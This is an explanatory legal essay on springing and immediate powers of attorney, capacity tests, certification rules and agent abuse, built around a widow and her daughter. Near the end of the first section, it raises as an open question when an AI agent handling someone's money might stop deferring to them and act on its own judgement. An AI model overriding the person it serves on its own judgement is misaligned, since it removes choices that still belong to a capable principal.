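# When an agent may take over: springing powers of attorney, decision-specific capacity and the threshold for AI agents

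## Powers of attorney and the loss of capacity

A power of attorney is a record in which one person, the principal, gives another, the agent, authority to act in the principal's place. These definitions follow the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers appointed by the US states, drafted the Act as a model that each state legislature may adopt, alter or ignore. The Act covers property and money, while other laws govern powers to make health-care decisions.

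Suppose a widow signs a power of attorney naming her daughter as agent. The daughter can now pay bills from her mother's bank account and, if the document covers real estate, sign the papers to sell her mother's house. The daughter's signature binds her mother as if her mother had signed. An agent needs no legal training. Older documents use the term "attorney-in-fact" for an agent, but NCCUSL dropped it because the public confused attorneys-in-fact with lawyers.

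While the widow is well, she stays in charge. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law on agents, defines agency as a relationship in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". The daughter must follow her mother's lawful instructions, and her mother can end the arrangement by telling her it is over.

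After signing a power of attorney, the widow can still write cheques and sell the house herself. Whitton (2007), in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship*, cites the legal scholar Karen Boxx, who notes that a power of attorney leaves the principal's own authority intact. Whitton, the reporter (lead drafter) for the 2006 Act, contrasts such powers with guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to manage the affairs of a person it has found incapable. Courts have long struggled to protect people this way without removing rights they can still exercise. The English Law Commission gave an example in *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making* (1991). Under the law of that time, once the Court of Protection took over a person's property, that person lost the legal power to make any transaction with it except a will, even transactions they were able to make.

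### Why incapacity used to end the agent's authority

Suppose that the widow has a stroke and can no longer follow what her daughter does with the account. Under the common law, her incapacity ended the daughter's authority. *Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency* (Meiklejohn, 1986) traces the rule to the idea that agency rests on consent. An agent's acts bind a capable principal because the principal is exercising her own freedom of choice through the agent. A principal who cannot understand those acts cannot approve or forbid them, give instructions, notice a suspicious withdrawal or revoke the power, so only the agent is still making choices. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* (Mukatis, 1983) quotes an earlier Restatement that gave the principal's loss of capacity the same effect on the agent's authority as her death,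 for as long as the incapacity lasted.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but perversely it meant that the power lapsed just when the widow could no longer pay her own bills. Her daughter could then only ask a court for a guardianship, which Meiklejohn reports many people thought humiliating, expensive and cumbersome.

Judges did not always apply the rule that a power of attorney ends when the person who granted it loses capacity. In *Campbell v. United States*, a father had given his son a broad power of attorney in 1965. On December 9, 1976, the father had a cerebral hemorrhage and became incompetent. The next day the son used his father's money to buy a Treasury bond with a face value of $200,000, for about $155,000 by Meiklejohn's calculation. The bond paid little interest, but the government would accept it at full face value in payment of the father's estate tax. The father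 died 23 days after the purchase. The government argued that the power had ended when the father became incompetent, so he had never owned the bond. The court sided with the estate, and the estate probably saved around $20,000 as a result. The court stressed that on the day after the hemorrhage the son could not have known how long the incapacity would last.

The case shows both the usefulness of continuing authority and the worry behind the old rule, because the gain went to the heirs and the father was in no state to object. It also gave agents little to rely on. Meiklejohn found that courts upheld many completed transactions of this sort but said no when asked whether an agent should go on representing an incompetent principal.

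The old rule that incapacity ends an agent's authority still governs ordinary agencies in some places. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023), such an agency ends, for everyone who has notice, when the principal loses the capacity to contract. The American Law Institute now holds instead that the agent's authority lasts until the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. In *A principal's mental incapacity and "termination" of the agent's authority*, Leow (2024) considers automatic termination potentially unfair and proposes delaying it.

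### Durable powers

A durable power is a power of attorney that survives the principal's incapacity. Virginia was the first state to allow one, according to *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (Hook and Johnson, 2009). Under *An Act to provide for the continuation of certain agency powers* (General Assembly of Virginia, 1954), a principal only had to write that the power "shall not terminate on disability of the principal", or words to that effect. The agent's acts during the principal's incapacity then bound the principal as fully as if she had been well.

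The idea spread after the Uniform Probate Code, a model statute on estates and related matters, adopted it in 1969. The drafters intended the durable power for people of modest means, as a cheap equivalent to the trusts that let rich people have a trustee manage their assets in old age. It was a form of "senility insurance," in the words of the Code's prefatory note, which Meiklejohn quotes. A separate uniform act on durable powers followed in 1979, and every state eventually passed its own statute.

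Under those early statutes, the common-law rule still applied to any principal who omitted the special wording. NCCUSL reversed the presumption in its 2006 Act, which makes a power durable unless the document expressly provides that incapacity ends it. The drafters chose this default because they assumed that most principals want protection against guardianship. Virginia has since adopted the same default in the Code of Virginia's *Power of attorney is durable*.

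The rules on guardians also changed. Under Virginia's 1954 statute, a guardian appointed later could revoke the agent's authority, as the principal could have if she had kept her capacity. Under the 2006 Act, the agent's authority continues unless the court itself limits or ends it. The law now defers more to the choice the principal made while she had capacity.

This replaces supervision with consent given in advance, and it does not give the widow back the control the common law required. The drafters of the 2006 Act acknowledged the gap. They expected agents to act when nobody in the principal's position could watch them, so they wrote minimum duties for agents into the statute.

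### Non-durable, immediate and springing powers

The widow can now choose among three documents. A non-durable power suits a limited errand, such as having her daughter close the sale of the house while the widow travels. It takes effect when she signs and ends if she loses capacity. An immediate power also takes effect when signed but is durable, so the daughter can use the bank account next week and keep using it if her mother has a stroke. A springing power takes effect only when a stated future event occurs, usually the principal's incapacity. Until then the daughter has no authority. Section 109 of the 2006 Act permits springing powers but treats a power as immediate unless the principal specifies otherwise.

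With a springing power, somebody has to establish that the event has happened. The trigger is the event together with the proof of it that the document or the law requires. The determiner is the person entitled to declare that the event has occurred, who might be a doctor, a relative or the daughter herself.

A springing power gives the daughter authority when the widow loses capacity. An immediate power gives it to her from the first day, but somebody must still decide when the widow's instructions stop being binding. While the widow is capable, her decisions override her daughter's, so if she says that the house is not for sale, the daughter must not sell it. Once the widow can no longer make that decision, the daughter may have to disregard the same instruction.

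### What counts as incapacity

Capacity, in law, is the ability to make a decision for oneself. Lawyers have defined incapacity in different ways, by a person's status, by the outcome of a decision, and by how the person functions when making it. Suppose the widow has a diagnosis of early dementia and wants to sell her house to a neighbour for a third less than its market value.

Under a status approach, a person is treated as lacking capacity because they belong to a category, such as people with a particular diagnosis, regardless of what they can do. The Law Commission noted that these categories had historically included married women as well as minors and people "of unsound mind". Under the Lunacy Act 1890, certain detained patients automatically lost control of their property, without any enquiry into their abilities. Status is easy to establish and hard to dispute, but this approach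 wrongly treats everyone in the category who can decide as if they cannot.

An outcome approach judges a person's capacity by whether her decision seems sensible. It would find a widow incapable if she sold her main asset to a neighbour for a third less than its value, because no sensible person would accept that price. But capable people often make bad bargains, and some have reasons for them. The neighbour may have driven her to hospital for ten years. Under this approach, people could make their own decisions only when others agreed with them.

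The functional approach assesses how she reaches her decision. If she knows that she is selling her home, roughly what it is worth, and that she will have to live somewhere else, the decision is hers, whether it is generous or foolish. English common law had largely reached this position by 1991. The Law Commission described a presumption that people are capable and a test of whether the person understands in broad terms what she is doing and its likely effects. The decision did not have to be wise. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) likewise recommends assessing a person's decision-making ability, regardless of whether the person has a disability or what outcome they want.

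Functional tests are usually decision-specific, meaning they assess whether someone can make a particular decision when she has to make it. The widow may be able to decide about the house but not to manage an investment portfolio. According to *The relationship between capacity and credibility*, people consider such tests less discriminatory mainly for this reason, since they do not strip a person of all legal agency because she has a disability. Statutes can mix the approaches. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses a functional test but requires the inability to result from a mental disability or impairment.

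The United Nations committee that monitors the disability rights convention criticised all three approaches, including the functional one, in its General Comment 1. *Insanity, Disability and Responsibility* says the committee regards any assessment of decision-making ability as discriminatory if it takes account of a person's disability. As the Law Commission observed, families and carers also make rough assessments every day, often by instinct, and the tests they use may not match the legal ones. A daughter alarmed by the price of the house is quite likely to start from the outcome of the decision, whatever the statute requires.

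The 2006 Act has a two-part definition of its own. Incapacity means that an individual is unable to manage property or business affairs, for one of two sets of reasons:

- she has an impairment in the ability to receive and evaluate information, or to make or communicate decisions, even with the use of technological assistance; or
- she is missing, detained (which includes being in prison), or outside the United States and unable to return.

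The first part of the definition stresses the inability to manage over the impairment that causes it. Earlier uniform legislation used "disability", which NCCUSL replaced, reasoning that many disabled people manage their property well. The definition is still coarser than a decision-specific test, because it concerns a person's affairs in general. A widow who loses track of her monthly bills might meet it and still fully understand what selling the house would mean.

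The second part of the definition covers people who can't manage their property because of where they are, whatever their mental capacity. A widow stranded abroad may think as clearly as ever, but her daughter needs authority to act because the widow can't get to her house or bank. Some legislators were uncomfortable with defining incapacity to include both situations. Hook and Johnson report that Virginia removed detained people from the definition because prisoners there generally keep their legal capacity over property, and that Colorado added a warning against inferring from detention that someone lacks the capacity to sign a power of attorney.

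### Wrongful override and missed incapacity

Whichever definition applies, whoever judges the widow's capacity can make two mistakes. One is wrongful override, which means treating a capable person as incapable. If the widow understands the sale to the neighbour and her daughter blocks it as the product of dementia, the widow loses a choice that belonged to her. The other is missed incapacity, which means deferring to a person who cannot make the decision. The widow may lose the house if her daughter signs the papers on her instructions when she does not understand the sale. The daughter may not be able to tell which situation she is in when she has to act.

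Every trigger trades one of these errors against the other. If the daughter can take over after a single unpaid bill, she can act early in a real decline, but the same rule would take control from many capable people who forgot a bill. If she must wait for two medical reports and a court order, few capable people will lose control of their affairs, but the savings may be gone before the order arrives. Better evidence about the widow's abilities can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold alone cannot do.

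The harm from a mistake also varies between decisions. A blocked cheque can go out the next day, but a house is very hard to recover once sold, so a threshold that suits managing a bank account may be a poor one for selling a house.

What should determine when the daughter may stop deferring to her mother: a doctor's certificate, the signature her mother put on the document years before, or a fresh judgement about each decision? People now also use AI systems to pay bills, move money and answer correspondence on their behalf. The 2006 Act requires an agent to be a "person", which includes individuals, corporations, government agencies and other legal or commercial entities. Software is not on the list, so the Act does not set a point at which an AI agent may take over. It therefore leaves open what threshold, if any, should let such an agent stop deferring to the person it serves and act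 on its own judgement of their interests.

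## Authority that begins when incapacity is certified

A widow may be happy for her daughter to run her affairs if a stroke leaves her incapable, but not want her daughter reading her bank statements before then. A springing power suits her because she keeps control of her affairs for life unless someone certifies that she can no longer manage them.

### The case for waiting

Whitton favours immediate powers but concedes the appeal of delaying the agent's access until a need arises, which may never happen. Unless the document sets a limit, section 110 of the 2006 Act lets the agent use the power however many years have passed since the signing. If the widow signs an immediate power at 65 and has a stroke at 85, her daughter has access to the account for twenty years before her mother needs help. In that time the daughter might run up debts or marry someone the widow distrusts. The widow could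 revoke the power, but she would first have to notice the change.

The value of this protection depends on how often agents steal, which nobody had measured well when Whitton wrote. In a 2002 survey of US lawyers, 53% had come across fewer than five incidents of power-of-attorney abuse. Whitton also cites a more alarming magazine report that, in 80,000 cases of financial fraud reported in one year, more than two-thirds of the victims had lost money to someone close to them. But much exploitation of this kind involves no power of attorney, so a springing clause would not prevent it. Relatives and carers use the victim's bank card, or pressure her into opening a joint account or signing a deed.

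The privacy argument holds even if the daughter is honest. With an immediate power, she can deal with the bank from the first day and so learn what her mother has, what she spends and whom she gives money to. NCCUSL thinks privacy is the most likely reason some principals still choose springing powers, hoping they will never need anyone to act for them.

A certificate also helps outsiders such as a bank clerk, who cannot assess the widow's capacity but can check whether the document names a particular person to declare her incapacity and whether that person has signed. The certificate also gives the date when the widow was judged unable to manage. An immediate power shows the bank that the daughter has authority, but does not include that date. More than 70% of the lawyers in the 2002 survey agreed that a statute should provide a way to confirm that a springing power has taken effect.

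That survey is also the main evidence on what principals want. The Joint Editorial Board for Uniform Trusts and Estates Acts, which monitors uniform laws in this field, sent it to state bar sections and specialist lawyers' groups and received 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions. Of the lawyers who replied, 61% said their clients preferred immediate powers, 23% said their clients preferred springing ones, and 16% saw no trend. Yet 89% of the lawyers wanted statutes to authorise springing powers.

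These percentages count lawyers, so they do not show that 23% of principals prefer to wait. Clients will probably choose immediate powers if their lawyer always recommends them, and the figures leave out people who fill in a form at home. The 89% is more reliable because it records the lawyers' own opinion. If every lawyer answered both questions, at least 66% wanted the law to allow springing powers but did not say that their clients preferred them.

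### How section 109 works

Under section 109 of the 2006 Act, a power of attorney takes effect immediately unless the document postpones it to a future date, event or contingency. The drafters reasoned that an agent who can be trusted after the principal loses capacity should be trustworthy enough beforehand. A principal who disagrees has to write the delay into the document, and can choose an event other than incapacity. A widow could choose the day she moves into a care home, which is much easier to prove than incapacity.

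She may then name one or more people to make the determination, and they must put their finding in a written or electronic record. The Act does not require that they have medical training or that anyone examine her. She can even name her daughter, who is also her agent and would then bring her own authority into effect by signing. This is quick and free, but it gives up most of the protection of waiting, because the daughter can end the wait herself.

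If the widow chose incapacity as the event and named nobody, or if the person she named cannot or will not make the determination, the Act supplies a determiner. Who that is depends on which part of the Act's definition of incapacity applies:

- A physician may certify that she has an impairment that leaves her unable to manage her property. The model text offers "or licensed psychologist" in brackets, for each state to keep or replace.
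- A lawyer, a judge or an appropriate government official may certify that she is missing, detained or unable to return to the United States. NCCUSL's examples of officials include State Department officers, members of the uniformed services and police.

This fallback covers only incapacity. If the widow's power of attorney was to take effect when she moved to a care home, and she named no one to certify the move, section 109 does not specify who does so.

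No one can use the fallback as an appeal, either. Suppose the widow named her brother Thomas, and he signs a statement that she is incapacitated, but her doctor disagrees. Under section 109 the doctor's opinion does not override Thomas's, and anyone who wants to contest Thomas's determination must do so another way, such as in court.

The reverse case is less clear. Suppose Thomas visits his sister, finds her able to manage and declines to sign. He might count as "unwilling to make the determination", which would let the daughter look for a doctor willing to certify that her mother is incapacitated. NCCUSL's comment limits this fallback to cases where nobody has made an incapacity determination. Read literally, that includes this case, even though Thomas considered the question and found his sister capable.

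A determiner usually needs medical information, which US doctors must keep confidential under the federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Section 109 therefore lets a determiner whom the principal has named act as her "personal representative" under HIPAA. When Thomas asks for her records, her doctors must then respond as they would to her, but he gains no say over her medical care. If the widow named nobody, her daughter will probably be the one asking a doctor for a certificate, but section 109 gives her no right to see the records on which it would be based.

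Section 110 of the Act lists the events that end a power, among them death, revocation and any end point written into the document. The return of capacity is not on the list, so if the widow recovers from her stroke, her daughter keeps the authority unless the widow revokes the power.

### Stricter and looser versions

States that adopt the Act often change the fallback. Utah's version, as given in FindLaw's *When power of attorney is effective*, accepts certification by a physician but not by a psychologist. According to Hook and Johnson, the version that Virginia's legislature passed in 2009 required both the principal's attending physician and a second physician or clinical psychologist to certify incapacity after a personal examination. Nevada dropped the provision for lawyers, judges and officials.

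Florida began to allow springing powers of attorney on January 1, 2002, according to *Durable powers of attorney*, but it rejects nearly all of those signed since October 1, 2011. Under the current rule, in the Florida Senate's *When power of attorney is effective* (2025), a power is ineffective if it postpones its start to a future date or event. Elder Needs Law's *Florida Power of Attorney Act* notes an exception for military powers. Springing powers signed before October 1, 2011 can still take effect if the physician with primary responsibility for the principal's care swears an affidavit that the principal lacks the capacity to manage property.

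A widow who signs a springing form in Florida today creates no power at all, not even an immediate one, and her daughter may discover this only when the bank turns her away. A principal can also delay an agent's authority by holding back the document itself. Whitton mentions lawyers who keep a signed power in escrow and release it once they determine that the client is incapacitated.

Delaying the agent's authority until incapacity suits health care, because a patient who can decide for herself can tell the doctor what she wants. Under Wisconsin's statute on health-care powers, unless the document says otherwise, the agent's authority begins when two clinicians have personally examined the principal and signed a statement that she lacks capacity. At least one must be a physician. The other may be, for example, a nurse practitioner, or a physician assistant whose supervising physician vouches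 for their competence to assess capacity. Neither clinician may be related to her or know that they have a claim on her estate. Old age, eccentricity and physical disability, even together, are not enough for a finding of incapacity. While the principal has capacity, her wishes override the power "at all times".

Section 109 contains none of these conditions, which guard mainly against wrongful override. The conditions are easy to meet in a hospital, where clinicians are already present. But if a widow living at home had an unpaid gas bill, someone would have to take her to two appointments before anyone could pay it for her.

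In Quebec, a court makes the final decision. A person plans for incapacity by signing a protection mandate, which, according to the Government of Quebec's *Having a protection mandate homologated*, has no effect until a court confirms it (homologation). The agent must obtain a medical assessment from a physician and a psychosocial assessment, usually from a social worker, then file both with the Superior Court along with the mandate and the results of searches of two registers. A judge, a court clerk or a notary interviews the principal unless serious health problems prevent it. If the court finds the principal incapable and confirms the mandate, the agent's name appears in a public register.

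The interview gives the principal a chance to show an official outside her family that she can still manage. But Éducaloi's *Homologation* says that the process costs from several hundred to several thousand dollars, and that gathering the documents alone takes at least six months. Until the judgment, the agent cannot use the principal's bank account to pay her bills. Six months may be a reasonable wait before selling a house, but it is too long to leave an electricity bill unpaid.

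Unlike section 109, Quebec law provides a procedure for ending the agent's authority when the principal recovers. According to the Government of Quebec's *The mandator’s rights*, the principal or her agent files new medical and psychosocial assessments with the court. If nobody close to her objects, the mandate ends 30 days after the court sends notice, and the agent must hand over a final report with receipts.

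In Japan, the agent's authority begins when a family court appoints a supervisor for the agent. Under the *Act on the Voluntary Guardianship Contract* (1999, Japanese Law Translation), the principal signs a contract before a notary while she is well. Once a mental disorder has left her unable to appreciate her situation adequately, she, her spouse, a relative or the agent may ask the court to appoint the supervisor. If someone else makes the request, the court needs her consent unless she can no longer express her wishes. The court will refuse if the agent has sued her or has a record of serious misconduct.

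The supervisor may not be the agent's spouse, sibling, parent or child, so the widow's daughter could not propose her own husband for the role. The supervisor can demand accounts at any time, reports regularly to the court, and represents the principal when her interests conflict with the agent's. A doctor's certificate determines whether the agent may start, but it does not appoint anyone to monitor what the agent does next.

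Few people have made full use of the arrangement. In a 2026 report on promoting these contracts (*任意後見制度の利用促進*), Japan's Ministry of Justice counted about 250,000 people, principals and agents combined, whose contracts had no supervisor. About 180,000 had signed at least three and a half years earlier. Many of the principals are presumably still well, and the count does not show how many have lost capacity without anyone going to court. *認知機能の低下への備えは十分か* (Yoshimura, 2026), an analysis for the Daiwa Institute of Research, finds that far fewer people use voluntary guardianship than ordinary court-ordered guardianship, and treats the burdens of notarisation and supervision as obstacles.

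In February 2026, a Japanese government advisory council adopted a reform outline that relaxes the requirement to appoint a supervisor at the start. Parliament passed the wider overhaul of guardianship on June 17, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System*. The guardianship changes must take effect within two and a half years of promulgation, according to the ministry's summary, *民法等の一部を改正する法律* (2026).

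Under England's Enduring Powers of Attorney Act 1985, an enduring power could operate from the day it was signed. Once the agent had reason to believe that the principal "is or is becoming" mentally incapable, the agent had to apply to register the power with the court, but did not need a medical certificate to apply. If the principal became incapable before then, the agent could do very little until registration was complete.

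The words "is becoming" let the agent start the paperwork during the decline, so that the authority could be in place by the time the principal needed it. But they also let the agent, who stood to gain control, judge when to register the power, even while the principal could still make many of her own decisions. In 2007 England replaced enduring powers with lasting powers of attorney, which can also cover decisions about a person's welfare. Enduring powers made before then remain valid.

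### Drafting a trigger for the widow

Many American springing powers used a standard phrase from the early statutes. According to *The Durable Power of Attorney Applications and Limitations*, a principal who wanted to delay the agent's authority wrote that the power "shall become effective upon the disability or incapacity of the principal".

Suppose the widow signs a document with those words and nothing more. She breaks her hip and spends two months in a wheelchair, but her mind is as clear as ever. She now has a disability, so her daughter could argue that the power has taken effect. A year later the widow begins to forget her bills. Her daughter takes the document to the bank with a doctor's note that mentions "some memory problems". The clerk cannot tell whether that amounts to incapacity, or whether this doctor is entitled to decide. When the daughter asks for a firmer letter, the doctor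 refuses to discuss the widow without the widow's permission. Even if the bank accepts the note, the document doesn't include any rule for when the daughter should stop.

In a state that has adopted section 109, the widow could sign something closer to this:

> My daughter's authority begins when my brother Thomas signs and dates a statement that I cannot manage my property because, even with technological help, I can no longer take in and weigh information, or make or communicate decisions. If Thomas is unable or unwilling to consider the question, my friend Ruth may do so in his place. A written finding that I can still manage is also a determination. Whoever signs the statement must first have a written opinion supporting it from a physician or licensed psychologist who has examined me in person within the past 30 days and is neither my relative nor my heir. My age, a physical disability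 or an unwise purchase is not enough. Whoever signs must keep the opinion, attach the statement to this document and give me a copy of both. From the day I sign this document, Thomas and Ruth may see my health records and speak to my doctors, but only to decide whether I can manage my property. Each statement lasts for 12 months, after which my daughter's authority pauses until Thomas or Ruth signs a new one on the same terms. Her authority also pauses if either of them states in writing that I can manage my property again. A pause does not end this power of attorney.

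The standard follows the first half of the Act's definition, so a broken hip no longer triggers the daughter's authority. Because it omits the second half, she could not act if her mother were stranded abroad. A widow who travels often might want to restore that half. The examination, the bar on relatives and heirs, and the list of insufficient grounds come from Wisconsin's health-care rule, but with one clinician instead of two to save time. The sentence about a finding that the mother can still manage addresses the gap in section 109 by preventing the daughter from treating Thomas's "no" as a failure to act and turning to a doctor.

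Wisconsin attaches the clinicians' statement to the power, which makes sense for a document that other clinicians will read. The widow's power will go to banks and perhaps an estate agent. If the medical opinion were attached, she would lose much of the privacy that led her to choose a springing power. Under the redraft, outsiders see only Thomas's dated statement. Section 119 of the Act protects a bank that accepts a notarised power in good faith, without knowing of any defect in the agent's authority, so its clerks have little reason to ask for the diagnosis.

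The privacy release has to take effect before the rest of the document. If it took effect only once the widow was incapacitated, Thomas would need her records to establish her incapacity but could not get them until he had established it. Section 109 already solves this problem for a person named to determine incapacity, but an explicit release is still useful if she later sees a doctor in a state that has not adopted the Act.

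The end date needs the most care. Under section 110, a power ends when its terms provide. If the widow had written that the power expires after a year, it could expire while she was too ill to sign another, and her daughter would have to ask a court for guardianship. The redraft puts the time limit on the statement instead, so the power survives and Thomas can renew the statement. Each renewal requires a new examination, which gives the widow a regular chance to take back control if she has recovered, without starting a dispute.

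The redraft still depends on other people's cooperation. If the widow refuses to see a doctor, or the doctor will not put an opinion in writing, Thomas cannot sign and her daughter cannot pay the bills. The widow could remove the requirement for a medical opinion and let Thomas rely on his own judgement. Her daughter could then act within a day, but only Thomas's judgement would protect the widow from losing control while she was still capable.

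## Authority that begins at signature

If the widow signed an immediate power of attorney, her daughter could pay the gas bill without anyone first having to certify that the widow was incapable.

### The argument from trust

Whitton addresses the drafters' argument for immediate powers to the principal herself. If the widow trusts her daughter to handle her money once she can no longer check what happens to it, she should also trust her daughter now, while the widow can still read the bank statements, give instructions and revoke the power. If she doesn't, Whitton thinks the widow should reconsider her choice of agent.

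This argument works well against a principal who suspects her agent, but less well against one who doesn't need an agent yet. Once the widow is incapable, the alternative to trusting her daughter is probably a guardianship, so some risk of theft may be worth accepting. While she is well, she can pay her own bills, and accepting the same risk gains her very little. So she can trust her daughter with the account later and still refuse her access today. To answer this objection, Whitton has to show that early authority is useful in itself.

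Some uses of an immediate power have nothing to do with losing capacity. If the widow has flu, breaks her hip or is away on the day of a house sale, she may want her daughter to act for a week, but a power that starts only at incapacity would give her daughter no authority. An immediate power also suits a slow decline. The daughter can take over the investments one year and the household bills the next, as her mother needs it, and nobody has to declare in writing that her mother is incapable. Whitton regards such a declaration as a stigma.

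Whitton prefers immediate powers mainly because they let mother and daughter make decisions together while the mother can still explain herself. She draws on the legal scholar Marshall Kapp, who wrote about older people "neither fully decisionally incapacitated nor totally independent", such as a housebound person who can't get to the bank but can decide what to do with her money. If she and her family manage the money together, they learn what she would want later, and she learns how they would act for her. The widow might discover that her daughter loses receipts or disapproves of her gifts to the church, and choose someone else. Under a springing power, she wouldn't see her daughter act as agent until she could no longer judge the results.

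The mother and daughter could also talk about money under a springing power. Whitton admits that there is little evidence that principals and agents often have such conversations, and some principals never tell the agent that the document exists. An immediate power gives them an occasion to talk but doesn't ensure that they will.

Under English law, a principal who makes a power of attorney over her money can let her agents act as soon as it is registered, or only once she has lost capacity, according to the official guide, *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney*. While she has capacity, they need her permission to act. Under a health and welfare power, they cannot act until she lacks the capacity to decide. Registration took an average of 45 working days in the year to March 2026, according to the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026*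 (2026).

Under an immediate power, the question of the mother's capacity comes up only when she and her daughter disagree. A springing power requires someone to decide whether the mother has capacity before the daughter can pay even a bill her mother wants paid.

### How certification fails

Suppose the widow signed a bare springing power years ago and has now lost track of her money. Her daughter asks the family doctor for a letter, and the doctor declines to write one. The geriatrician Kernisan says in *How to Avoid Problems Due to Aging Incapacity* that most doctors have no training in judging an older person's long-term capacity, and that she has seen doctors disagree about the same patient. Some people have no regular doctor. Without certification, the agent usually has no authority and banks may turn her away, according to *What happens if a doctor will not certify incapacity* by Pierce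 Law, a North Carolina firm.

The fallback in section 109 of the 2006 Act helps if the problem is limited to one doctor, because another may certify the principal's incapacity instead. But no physician is required to certify it, and one who has never met the principal may be even more reluctant than her own doctor.

The daughter may then ask to see the medical records, and here she meets the federal privacy law, HIPAA. Probate & Property's *What Estate Lawyers Need to Know about HIPAA and ‘Protected Health Information’* (2004) sets out the problem for a power that requires doctors' opinions:

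1. The doctors may not disclose the widow's condition without permission from her or her "personal representative", meaning someone with legal authority to make her health-care decisions.
2. The widow is already incapacitated, so she cannot give permission.
3. Her daughter cannot give it either, because any authority she has under the power has not begun.
4. That authority cannot begin until the doctors give their opinions.

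Doctors have reason to be careful, since the article puts the penalty for a basic violation at up to $50,000 and a year in prison. Exceptions for relatives let a doctor tell the daughter what she needs to know to help with her mother's care, for example when she collects a prescription. But these exceptions are hard to read as permission to write to a bank about her mother's mental capacity.

A separate health-care power may not help the daughter get the records. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says that the agent under such a power is the patient's personal representative if the power is "currently in effect", but some health-care powers also take effect only on incapacity. If the daughter's power covers only money, she has no right to the records even after it takes effect, according to an archived HHS answer, *May personal representatives access health information*.

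Section 109 would treat a named determiner, such as the widow's brother Thomas, as her personal representative. But the federal department reserves that status for people with authority over health care, which Thomas does not have. Two years before the Act, Probate & Property argued that nobody can be a personal representative solely for disclosure. A cautious hospital could therefore refuse Thomas even in a state that has adopted section 109.

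A safer remedy is for the widow to sign a separate privacy authorisation while she is well, instead of including the release in her redrafted power. The authorisation must identify the information, who may release it, who may receive it and for what purpose. It must also give an expiry date or event and explain how she can revoke it. The article recommends a separate sheet because the hospital must keep a copy and has no reason to read about the rest of her affairs.

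Even a daughter with plenty of medical evidence may lack the document that the power of attorney requires. In 2015 Linda Owen Miller, of Kentucky, signed a power that would take effect "only upon my disability as confirmed by my personal physician in writing". On December 6, 2017, her agent used it to create a trust that named Marcy Doolin as beneficiary. The next day a court entered a judgment that Miller was disabled. After Miller died in 2022, Doolin asked the courts to uphold the trust, and Miller's brother, who was administering the estate, opposed her. The trial court accepted that Miller had been disabled when the agent acted. But no one could show that her personal physician, Francis Weinstock, had confirmed it in writing, and an MRI report, another doctor's report and the disability judgment were no substitute. In *Doolin v. Owen* (McNeill, 2025), the appeal court agreed that the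 trust had been void from the start.

Miller had apparently signed a looser power in 2016, but the agent had used the 2015 one. Section 109 might not have saved the trust either, because its fallback applies when the named person is unable or unwilling to decide, and McNeill mentions no refusal by Weinstock. The Act's standard definition of incapacity helps when a document merely says "incapacity", but it does not replace a stricter condition that the principal chose. The outcome may not have been a bad one, since a principal who insists on her own doctor's word may want to prevent this sort of transaction, in which an agent commits her property for someone else's benefit.

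A doctor may also certify incapacity too readily. Kernisan saw a woman whom hospital staff had diagnosed with severe dementia after a neuropsychological evaluation. Because of this diagnosis, her agent had taken over and moved her to a care facility. Three months later she was much better than the diagnosis suggested, though she would probably still have struggled with her finances, and she was unhappy about the move. Her own decisions should in principle prevail again if she has recovered capacity, but Kernisan says a person with that diagnosis may need a court to get control back. Section 109 does not require the doctor to give evidence or say how long the incapacity is likely to last.

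Even when the daughter has a letter, the bank may want to investigate for itself. *LP12 Make and register your lasting power of attorney* warns that banks sometimes ask for written confirmation of incapacity before they will deal with an agent, who may have to go back to a doctor, social worker or care home to get it. The 2006 Act includes rules that states can adopt to make a bank liable for wrongly refusing a notarised power, but these rules do little to help an agent when the bank doubts that the power has taken effect.

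Meanwhile the bills fall due. Section 109 sets no deadline for a determination and gives the daughter no temporary authority to make urgent payments. If her mother still has the capacity to sign a new power of attorney, Pierce Law recommends doing so. Otherwise the family may have to ask a court for guardianship.

How often this happens is unknown. Pierce Law gives no figures, and because the firm drafts replacement documents, it has some financial interest in the problem seeming common. *Doolin* is an inheritance dispute, so it shows how strictly a court may read a trigger but not how many families wait for a doctor. Removing the trigger does not guarantee prompt payment either. The Office of the Public Guardian describes agents who already had authority but let care-home fees go unpaid until the home served an eviction notice, because they could not decide whether to sell the principal's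 house or defer the payment.

### Abuse from the first day

The objection to Whitton is that a dishonest daughter can start stealing on the day her mother signs. Besides the 2002 survey, Whitton cites two older ones, and both suggest abuse is uncommon. In a questionnaire that E. Thomas Schilling reported on in 1995, 68% of lawyers had no personal knowledge of any case of abuse, and most of the others knew of only one or two. In David English and Kimberly Wolff's 1996 survey, 62% of lawyers thought that at most 1% of the powers they had drafted or knew of were misused.

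These figures include only abuse that lawyers noticed. A lawyer may never hear of a power again after the client signs it, and victims often tell no one. Whitton also notes that nobody had studied whether abuse is more common when people sign without a lawyer. Even a 1% rate of misuse would mean more than 100,000 cases among the 10.6 million powers now registered in England and Wales.

The Office of the Public Guardian keeps that register and investigates complaints about agents there. In the year to March 2026, it received 13,183 concerns, 17% more than the year before. It accepted 3,645 of them (28%) for investigation and directed the rest elsewhere. Of the investigations it completed, 13% led to court action and 5% to some other remedy, such as asking the agent for revised accounts. The remaining 82% needed no further action.

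There was about one concern for every 800 registered powers, but this is not a rate of abuse, because some concerns were about court-appointed deputies and an investigation can clear the agent. The 82% is also hard to interpret, because it includes both problems resolved during the investigation and complaints with no evidence behind them. The investigation counts don't show a clear trend either. They rose from 2,849 to 3,647 in one year, according to the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2023 to 2024*, but the number accepted has since stayed fairly level while complaints have grown. The agency attributes the latest small fall partly to stricter screening.

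The biggest gap in these data is on the point where Whitton and her critics disagree. According to the Office of the Public Guardian's *Investigations at OPG* (2026), the agency cannot investigate if the principal still has capacity, so it has no record of how much agents steal in the years when a springing power would have kept them out. If the widow's daughter steals under an immediate power while the widow still has capacity, the agency can only direct the widow to others, such as the police or the local authority. It cannot recover her money whether or not she has capacity.

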